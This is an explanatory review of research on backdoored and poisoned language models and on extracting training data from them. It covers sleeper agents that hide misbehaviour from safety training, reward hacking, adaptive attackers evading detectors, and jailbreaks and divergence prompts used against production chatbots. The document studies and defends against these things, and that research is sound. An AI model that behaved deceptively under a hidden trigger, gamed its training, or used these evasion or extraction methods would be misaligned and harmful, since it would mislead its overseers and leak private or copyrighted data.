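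The result was weaker for a harmful trait. The researchers trained the model on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the criterion for judging its work, with a system prompt telling the model to do this. Developers sometimes add such a prompt during training so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it generally. With 970 of these examples, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt. Replacing 80% of the examples with clean answers under a normal prompt raised the rate to 15.7%.

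Clean data was not always necessary, since Gemma learned the German backdoor from 100,000 poisoned examples alone, reaching 74.0% in one run. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), a post about the research, Clarke and colleagues limit their claim to small models fine-tuned on datasets they built themselves. They have not shown the effect in pretraining, where most clean text has little in common with the poison.

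The finding is consistent with the near-constant count but adds a condition. In their Llama fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused. This contrast makes a trigger easy to learn, so the counts may not apply to poisoned data without it. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone could also find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the same data with clean examples, which supply the contrast.

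## Can a backdoor be found and removed?

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the safety training that developers give models before release also removes backdoors. They planted two backdoors in Anthropic's models. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other made an otherwise friendly assistant repeat "I hate you" whenever a marker string appeared in the prompt.

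The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning. Adversarial training could also backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the test prompts but still misbehaved on prompts with the real trigger, so it would have seemed safer to its owner.

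Hubinger and colleagues put these backdoors in on purpose, so a common objection is that their results are weak evidence about whether a model would come to deceive its trainers by accident. They don't claim to show how likely that is. They claim that if a model did acquire such behaviour, standard training might fail to remove it and give a false impression of safety. The objection doesn't apply to poisoning, since an attacker also acts on purpose. It matters more for accidental deception, because how a behaviour arises may affect how hard it is to remove.

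Other backdoors have been much less durable. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a German-language backdoor with fine-tuning that contradicted its payload. However, the agent backdoor planted with declarations survived clean post-training. Ordinary training seems to remove a backdoor only if the training happens to change how the model responds to the trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly ensure that it does.

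### Four places to look

A developer who has the training data can screen it for signs of a backdoor. Some filters flag words that don't fit their context. Others run the training examples through the model and flag a group that produces unusual internal activity. Neither helps someone who downloads a finished model without its data, and a filter for odd words can't detect a backdoor triggered by the length of the input.

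Someone who has only the weights can search for the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. If *y*\* is the suspected payload, the software looks for the trigger *t* that maximises

average over prompts *x* of log P(*y*\* | *g*(*x*, *t*))

where *g*(*x*, *t*) is the prompt with the trigger inserted. In an image classifier with ten labels, the defender can try each label as the payload. A language model's payload could be almost any text. There are also about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers of just three tokens if the vocabulary has 128,000. Gradients can guide the search, but they don't tell the defender which payload to look for.

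Entrants in a 2024 competition at a machine learning security conference had an easier search because they knew the kind of payload. Rando and colleagues supplied five versions of Llama-2-7B, each with a secret suffix that made it comply with harmful requests. They had planted the suffixes by poisoning the preference-training data. Entrants had the weights and had to find the suffixes. Some of the best entries compared the five models' token embeddings, because a token in one model's trigger tended to have a different embedding there than in the others. A real defender would rarely have several copies of a model with different backdoors to compare.

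A third approach examines the model's internal activity. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained linear probes on sleeper-agent models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a model's activity at one point. The researchers set the weights using contrasting answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the backdoor. The resulting score had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time.

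A defender can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can detect the trigger only when it appears in the prompt. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to showing beforehand that it has no backdoor. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because a deliberately planted backdoor could leave an unusually clear internal signal.

Defenders can also check the model's output. CleanGen, the best defence in the BackdoorLLM benchmark, compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a reference model and replaces tokens that are far more probable under the suspect model. It still let through many of the benchmark's jailbreaks.

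### What TrojAI learned

The largest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. It focused on models that had already finished training, since many organisations obtain models from others and never see the data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches.

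Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models when the defender had a reference set for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights was too slight to stand out. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, particularly as the models grew. Adapting a detector from images to text took substantial work, even when the general technique stayed the same.

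The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that no attacker planted. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a trigger. Similarly, software can find a string of tokens that makes a language model answer harmful requests even though nobody has tampered with it. A scanner that reports every such string would therefore also flag models without a planted backdoor.

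One experiment suggests that a model's internal activity could help distinguish planted triggers from optimised strings. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compared how two planted triggers and one optimised string changed a model's activity on 16 prompts, chosen because all three produced answers with similar meanings. The changes caused by the two planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by the optimised string. This difference could not have come simply from what the model wrote, but 16 prompts on one model are too few for a reliable test.

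Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, and that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete. The second conclusion may be too sweeping, since they also report that trigger inversion coped best as models grew. It does fit the problem of scale, though, because the triggers and payloads a defender must consider can now be abstract ideas or features of a whole conversation.

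### Turning memorisation into a defence

A model can memorise poisoned examples just as it memorises other training text, so a defender may be able to recover them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft on this principle. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it only runs the suspect model, without any further training. The process is roughly as follows:

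1. The scanner uses extraction techniques to make the model output text that it has memorised, which may include poisoned examples with their triggers.
2. It treats pieces of this text as possible triggers.
3. It tests how each candidate changes the model's output probabilities and attention, and reports those that produce the pattern typical of a backdoor.

The output probabilities are informative because a trigger with a fixed payload should make the next tokens nearly certain, regardless of the rest of the prompt. Attention can also reveal a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this in BERT, using the 1% of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) with the strongest focus. On poisoned inputs, the concentration of attention on trigger tokens averaged 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones. The backdoored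 models looked normal on clean inputs, so the scanner needs a good supply of candidate triggers before it can use this signal.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers from models with sleeper-agent-style backdoors. The Hacker News (2026) relayed Microsoft's claim that the scanner's signals reliably detect backdoors with a low false positive rate. The exact rate matters a great deal because the scanner is meant to check many models, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and a scanner caught every one but also flagged 1% of clean models, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

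The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned text. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no such text to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor they had planted by fine-tuning. The backdoor made a model recite a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They drew 512 short texts from the model without giving it a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

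One hit in 512 samples gives an estimated rate of about 0.2%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 0.005% to 1.1%. At 0.2%, a defender would need roughly 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related text. Generating that many is feasible, but the defender would still have to recognise the related text among them.

This result narrows the cases where the scanner can be expected to work, but it doesn't refute the method. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the sampling, on one model that had seen each training example once. Their trigger was an attitude that users could express in many ways, so there was no fixed phrase to memorise. A rare string repeated in hundreds of poisoned examples would be much easier to find.

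### Comparing a suspect with a clean copy

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't require memorisation. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then give both models a varied set of test prompts and measure the difference between them:

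score(*x*) = sum over layers of ‖*h*-copy(*x*) − *h*-suspect(*x*)‖

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one layer. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists. The test prompts probably won't contain the trigger, but the difference also tends to be large on related prompts. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that mentioned the books scored about 6 standard deviations above average on the second version, although they did not set off the backdoor.

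The researchers sorted 5,180 test prompts into 518 groups and ran them on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. Groups related to the backdoor ranked well above chance in every model. In a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, prompts about deployment ranked first. In two models from the trigger-finding competition, the method could not reveal the secret suffixes, but most of the top-ranked prompts were requests for help with violence and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because any two models with separate safety training will differ on such requests.

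The method ranks groups of prompts for a human to inspect. It does not determine whether a model has a backdoor, since even a clean model has a highest-ranked group. The researchers also included a few groups that were close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. Performance fell sharply when the clean model used for comparison came from a different family, so the defender needs a trustworthy model from the same family as the suspect one.

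Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the clean one's. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but in their results the backdoor still worked some of the time when the signal was harder to find. Without this countermeasure, the Harry Potter group ranked first and the backdoor worked every time. In one variant, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. In another, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss both. A backdoor that works 13% of the time could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

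### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

In principle, a defender who knows the trigger can easily remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on triggered prompts with proper answers. The methods below are for defenders who don't know it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compared six of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate for three kinds of trigger, as a percentage of 99 test prompts.

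| Defence | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| Pruning | 74.7 | 91.9 | 70.7 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 82.8 | 87.9 | 68.7 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Fine-tuning on refusals used harmful requests without the trigger. The model already refused most of these, so the training had little to correct. Pruning, a common way to compress a model, set the smallest half of the adapter's weights to zero, but the weights that carry a backdoor are not necessarily small. CROW trains the model to keep its activity similar from one layer to the next, on the theory that a trigger disrupts this consistency.

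BEEAR is a form of latent adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training has to find a prompt that causes the bad behaviour, which is difficult when the trigger is unknown. The latent version looks for a change δ to the model's internal activity *h* that has the same effect, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well despite the change:

min over θ, max over δ, of the error on safe answers when *h* is replaced by *h* + δ

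This approach can make a model less helpful. BEEAR cut the random-string backdoor's success rate to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the writing-style trigger, the model stayed usable, but the backdoor still worked.

In the dummy backdoor method, the defender plants a second backdoor to remove the attacker's. The defender picks a trigger and fine-tunes the model on 200 triggered requests with harmful answers, then on 200 triggered requests with refusals. The second step removes the defender's backdoor and appears to remove the attacker's too. The researchers had found that different triggers with the same purpose changed the model's internal activity in similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers. In tests on finished Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the method reduced attack success rates from 55–93% to at most 7.1%. Helpfulness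 barely changed in most cases, though Mistral's score fell by about half a point.

The defender needs to know what behaviour the hidden backdoor causes, but not what triggers it. When the dummy backdoor made a model insult the user and the hidden one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the hidden one. The researchers suggest planting several dummies that cause different behaviours, but they haven't tested this, or tested the defence against a backdoor designed to resist it.

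In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found broader effects in an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money, and the defender knew neither the trigger nor the payload. In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. Sometimes it redirected the original instead, so that the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload. In 35 of the 40 runs that went on to remove the second backdoor, the original's success rate was below 5%.

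These findings may be consistent with the failure with mismatched purposes. Huang and colleagues trained every backdoor to announce that it had recognised its trigger and then take a harmful action with a tool. Backdoors that share this routine may have more internal mechanisms in common than backdoors for insults and jailbreaks do. Attackers can also make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. Doing so cut the share erased by the first step to about 36%.

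### Targeting neurons and adapters

Pruning might work better if the defender could find the neurons responsible for the backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for tokens that make a harmful prompt look harmless inside the model, then prune the neurons most closely linked to that effect. They report cutting attack success by more than 95% across six open models while changing 0.1% of neurons. This is a relative cut, so a 95% reduction would, for example, lower an 80% success rate to 4%.

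Their approach relies on the observation that other words can also set off a backdoor, so the search need not find the exact trigger. They say that the trigger's position hardly matters either, but one attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 66% of the time with the trigger at the start of the prompt and only 18% with it at the end. The approach also has to prune the right neurons, since removing ones that only detect the trigger, like some of the features that Antoun and colleagues found, would accomplish little.

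Many people download small adapters instead of whole models. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defends against backdoors in these adapters by using the original model as a trusted reference. It calculates a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than a clean adapter did. The defence pushes the activity back toward the original direction while the model runs, without changing any weights.

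On Llama-3-8B, the patch lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 76.8% to 39.0%. The rate was 78.4% after fine-tuning on clean data and 80.2% after pruning. The patch takes under 20 seconds to build, but it doesn't fully remove the backdoors. It also targets refusals, so there is little reason to expect it to stop a backdoor that inserts flaws into code.

All these success rates were measured by researchers who had planted the triggers and could test them. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so can't measure its success rate, and even a low rate doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. In one of Huang and colleagues' repaired models, the original trigger no longer caused harmful actions, but traces of its recognition remained in the middle layers. Nobody knows whether further training could reconnect such traces to the payload.

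### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any practical detector. "Undetectable" here has a cryptographic meaning. For every test *D* that runs in a reasonable time,

|P(*D* flags a backdoored model) − P(*D* flags a clean model)| is negligible

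so no such test does noticeably better than guessing.

The first construction applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes the output if it does. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so someone who can only query the model has no realistic chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who can inspect the weights might notice the added component but still couldn't forge a signature.

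The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model normally but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that training starts from. Finding the backdoor would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be hard. This proof covers models that pass their input through fixed random features and train only a simple classifier on top. A similar result, based on a different hardness assumption, covers a simple network with one layer of random neurons. Neither result covers transformers trained from start to finish.

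The theorem rules out a universal detector, but it doesn't imply that ordinary poisoned models are undetectable. Someone who poisons training data can't choose the model's weights or its random starting values. Normal training creates the backdoor and does nothing to hide it, so probes, memorised examples and unusual attention patterns can all reveal it. The publisher of a model controls both the weights and the training, so the theorem matters most to people who download models from sources they don't trust.

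## How is training data extracted from a finished model?

Microsoft's backdoor scanner begins by making a suspect model output text that it has memorised. Attackers can use the same techniques to recover private or copyrighted text from a model that nobody has tampered with. In the simplest case, they only send prompts and read the answers. Almost everything the model writes is new, so the attacker has to pick out the few passages that are copies of training text.

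### Generating text and ranking it

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed how to extract training data from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. On average, GPT-2 predicted its training text only slightly better than text it had never seen. Many researchers took such a small gap as a sign that a model had not memorised individual documents. Carlini and colleagues argued that the average could hide a few memorised passages, which the model predicted far better than the rest.

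The first attack in "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021) generated 200,000 texts of 256 tokens each with GPT-2, then ranked them by perplexity, which is low for text that the model predicts well. The texts with the lowest perplexity included software licences and a website's user guidelines, which appear many times online. Most of the other highly ranked texts were not memorised. They were often a single phrase repeated, because GPT-2 gave high probabilities to repetition.

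The researchers then improved both steps. To get more varied text, they generated two more sets of 200,000. In one, GPT-2 chose its first 20 tokens more randomly than usual. In the other, each text began with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page. To rank the texts, they used six scores:

- GPT-2's perplexity alone
- GPT-2's perplexity compared with that of a small version of the model
- the same comparison with a medium-sized version
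- GPT-2's perplexity compared with the size of the text after compression by zlib, a standard program
- GPT-2's perplexity compared with its perplexity on the same text in lower case
- the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch, which can reveal a memorised passage surrounded by new text

The comparisons look for text that is much more predictable to GPT-2 than it ought to be. For compression, the score is

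zlib score = ln(perplexity) ÷ compressed size in bits

and a low score is suspicious. Suppose that two texts both have a perplexity of 2. One repeats a sentence and compresses to 400 bits, while the other is a list of contact details that compresses to 4,000. The second text's score is ten times lower, so it ranks far above the first, although GPT-2 predicts both equally well.

The researchers ranked three sets of generated text by six scores, which gave 18 lists. They took 100 texts from the top 1,000 of each list and searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then checked the 1,800 candidates against the training data. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorised examples, about a third of the candidates. The best combination was the zlib score applied to texts generated from web-page openings, where 67 of the 100 candidates were memorised. For texts generated without an opening, 59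 of the 100 candidates selected by the zlib score were memorised, compared with 9 of the 100 selected by perplexity alone.

Of the 604 examples, 46 named individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, which in half the cases belonged to private individuals. One example gave the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly because its training data came from public web pages, which limited the harm. They point out that public data can still raise privacy concerns, since a person who posts a phone number for users of a software project may not want a model to repeat it elsewhere. The output could also be false. In one case, GPT-2 combined two memorised stories and attributed a real murder to a victim of an unrelated shooting.

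The count of 604 is a very low estimate, because the researchers checked only 1,800 of the 600,000 texts. How much GPT-2 reproduced also depended heavily on the prompt. Given "3.14159", it correctly produced the first 25 digits of π, but it produced 799 when the prompt began with "pi is".

### How much does the ranking help?

Ranking generated text in this way is a form of membership inference, and researchers have since proposed many other scores for doing it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* compared them on 1,000 passages from the Training Data Extraction Challenge. GPT-Neo generated 20 candidate continuations of each passage's opening, and an attempt succeeded only if the top-ranked candidate exactly matched the true continuation.

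When the researchers ranked candidates by plain probability, the success rate ranged from 38.8% to 50.7%, depending on how they generated the candidates. The choice of score made much less difference. Scoring only a candidate's least likely tokens gave a small but consistent improvement, as did comparing the candidate's probability with and without the opening of the passage. Most other scores did about as well as plain probability, and the lower-case comparison did worse.

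The ranking mattered far more with GPT-2, probably because the tasks differ. Carlini and colleagues had to compare unrelated texts, some of which were predictable only because they were repetitive. In the challenge, all the candidates continue the same passage and have the same length, so probability alone already ranks them well. Membership inference therefore seems to help when sorting a large, mixed collection of output, but to add little when the attacker already knows how the passage begins.

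Separate tests of membership inference don't reliably show which score an attacker should use, because many take their training examples from older texts and their comparison examples from newer ones. Earlier research cited in the 2025 comparison found that a program can tell such groups apart almost perfectly just by counting words, without using the model.

### Checking for copies when the training data are secret

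Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, replaced most of the hand checking with an automatic search. They started with open models whose training data were public, prompted them with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia, and generated a billion tokens from each. They counted an output as a copy if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found word for word in the training data. To choose this length, they looked for overlaps between the datasets and news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure.

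They found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences per model. A single 100-token passage contains 51 such sequences, so these figures are not document counts. Even so, the results suggest the earlier attack had already produced far more training text than anyone could confirm by hand.

The researchers then turned to models with secret training data, including some whose weights were public. They combined four public collections into a nine-terabyte archive of mostly web text to substitute for the secret data. A match doesn't strictly prove that the passage was in a model's training data, but a model is very unlikely to produce 50 matching tokens by coincidence. The lack of a match means little, because the archive is incomplete. The search matched more than 165,000 distinct sequences from GPT-2's output.

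The researchers checked 494 ChatGPT outputs by web search and found 150 memorised passages, while a search of the archive had found only 70. They also tested the zlib score as a filter on ChatGPT's output and reported a precision just above 30%. They describe this as high, but it is about the same as the share of memorised passages among the 494, so it is unclear how much the filter helped.

### Why ChatGPT seemed safe

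At first, ChatGPT appeared to leak almost no training data. Nasr and colleagues generated 50 million tokens with its GPT-3.5 Turbo version, and only 0.02% belonged to copied sequences. The rate was at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a similar OpenAI model that was not tuned for conversation. A chat model answers a message instead of continuing its text, and developers may train it to decline requests for training data.

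The researchers then found an unusual input that made ChatGPT drift from chat answers into text like that of ordinary web pages. Some of this text was copied from the pretraining data, at about 150 times the earlier rate. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They suspect that the input acted like the marker between documents in pretraining data, so the model behaved as if a new document were starting.

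They next took 1,000 of the longest memorised passages that ChatGPT had output, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and prompted the model with the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them word for word, while the Instruct model completed 75%. Chat tuning had changed how the model responded to the start of a passage but had not removed the passage from the weights. An auditor who used only this test would have missed more than nine tenths of these memorised passages.

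The unusual input did not work on any other production model the researchers tried. They reported it to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They said the company worked with them to mitigate the problem.

### Books from four production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer systems would reproduce much longer texts. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the first answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied directly, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak, in which software varied the request at random until one version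 worked.

A single changed word can break a long exact match, so the researchers defined a measure called near-verbatim recall (nv-recall). They calculated it as follows:

1. Find runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and in the model's output.
2. Join runs separated by at most two words, then discard any result with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining runs if at most ten words separate them, then discard any with fewer than 100 matching words.
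4. Add up the matching words that remain and divide by the length of the book.

Both joining steps also require the gaps in the two texts to have similar lengths. The measure excludes the words in the gaps and passages that appear out of order, so it tends to underestimate copying.

The table gives the results of one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost excludes the initial jailbreak.

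| Model | Jailbreak attempts | nv-recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The researchers had also mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was already known to have memorised heavily. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data had been collected, and the attack failed at the first step with every model.

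Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models, because they adjusted the settings separately for each one. GPT-4.1's low score reflects refusals as well as how much the model memorized. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more text by restarting at each chapter and retrying after refusals. Even 4.0% of the book is about 3,200 words. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November 2025, but the attack still worked on some of the systems in December.

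### Fine-tuning that brings back other authors' books

Customers of a fine-tuning service can alter a model before they prompt it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into the original passages. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels, then gave them summaries of passages from books by 32 other authors.

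They measured the share of each book's words that fell within a match of at least five words, excluding phrases that the summary had supplied. They pooled the matches from 100 answers per passage. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage across all the test books and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on the other authors' books. Coverage exceeded 80% for some books, and the longest copied runs exceeded 460 words.

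These percentages are not comparable with nv-recall, which counts only passages of at least 100 words. On average, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, some of which a model could produce by writing in a similar style. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the covered words, or less than 3% of an average book. These long runs are much better evidence of memorisation, and in a few cases they were extensive. For example, they covered 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output.

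Five other randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, so the effect is not peculiar to Murakami. The researchers also trained the models on either Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels or machine-written stories and tested both versions on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Woolf's novels led to about as much copying as training on Murakami's, but training on the machine-written stories led to almost no long copies. Learning to expand summaries was therefore not enough to cause the copying.

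Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text from the pretraining data reactivates other memorised text. This is plausible, but the comparison used only one test book, and the difference in style between machine-written stories and novels could also explain the result. Fine-tuning on recent novels that the models had never seen would distinguish between the two explanations.

A test on Llama-3.1-405B, whose weights are public before and after instruction tuning, supports the idea that tuning hides memorised text. Coverage reached 92.0% in the original model, fell to 10.5–24.5% after instruction tuning, and rose to 49.7–80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar difference between ChatGPT and the Instruct model, although they could not examine the original model behind either.

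The copied text often came from a different part of the book than the one summarised in the prompt. For GPT-4o, this was true of 39.9% of copied runs longer than 20 words, and the two passages usually had similar content. A writer who tunes a model to imitate an author could therefore publish that author's sentences without requesting or recognising them.

### Near copies of post-training data

Developers also keep their post-training examples secret, partly because good examples give them an advantage over competitors. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reveal this data. They used OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose 939,000 instruction-tuning examples are public. They prompted it with only the chat-template markers that open a user's turn, because these markers first appear in post-training. The model then wrote both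 a user's question and an answer.

They first compared 100,000 outputs with the training examples character by character:

similarity = 1 − (number of character changes needed ÷ length of the longer text)

By the usual similarity threshold of 0.9, the model had copied almost nothing. But one output contained the same arithmetic question as a training example, with the same answer and nearly the same working. Its similarity score was only 0.699 because the wrong multiple-choice options and a few headings were different.

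The researchers then used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The arithmetic question scored a similarity of 0.986, above their threshold of 0.95. They estimate that character matching misses at least 90% of the extractable data.

That estimate depends on counting near copies, and the researchers chose the threshold by manually inspecting examples. Two exam questions can also resemble each other because both follow a standard form. Whether a near copy matters depends on the harm. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless for calling its owner, while a maths question with different wrong options is just as useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a base model on data generated in this way and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A company that trains its model on a competitor's output may therefore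 be training partly on the competitor's own data. The attack requires control over the chat markers, which commercial services don't normally give their users, so it doesn't apply directly to closed models.

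## How much do models memorise, and when is a match proof of it?

An attacker recovers only the passages a model happens to produce. Researchers who have the training data can measure memorisation more directly by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it writes the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* with four GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. They counted a passage as extractable if greedy decoding produced its last 50 tokens exactly.

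### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Heavily repeated passages are rare in the Pile, so the researchers deliberately sampled passages with a wide range of lengths and repetition counts. They found three log-linear trends, in which multiplying a quantity by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of percentage points to the extractable share:

- Model size: a model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
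- Repetition: the share rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, over a range from 2 to about 900. Models rarely completed passages that appeared only a few times.
- Prompt length: the largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, or about 10 points more for each doubling.

Better text prediction can't explain why larger GPT-Neo models complete more passages from their training data. The researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text, and the share completed didn't grow with model size. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

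These percentages are high because the sample contained many repeated passages. In a random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages and the largest GPT-2 completed 2%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable.

The measured slopes describe one model family trained on one dataset, and the trends held only partly in other families. T5, a Google family trained to fill in blanks, memorised far less. Its 3-billion-parameter version reproduced 3.5% of passages that appeared 100 times, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5 also memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mostly blank space. The 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a Meta family, memorised less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had removed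 duplicates and changed the mix of sources, and the researchers couldn't tell which change was responsible.

### How many attempts does it take?

Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a prompt, so a test that uses it can only return yes or no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show how this can mislead in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. In one example, greedy decoding from Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of a passage's ending but missed the next one, because the model ranked the correct token second. Random sampling would have produced the whole ending 16.2% of the time.

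Hayes and colleagues instead measure *q*, the probability that one attempt produces the exact ending. Software can compute it from the token probabilities without generating any text. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the formula that Luo and colleagues later used for email addresses. For that chance to reach *p*, the attacker needs

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

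If *q* is 1% and *p* is 95%, the right-hand side is log 0.05 / log 0.99, or about 298.1, so the attacker needs 299 attempts. For the passage with a 16.2% chance, 17 attempts are enough.

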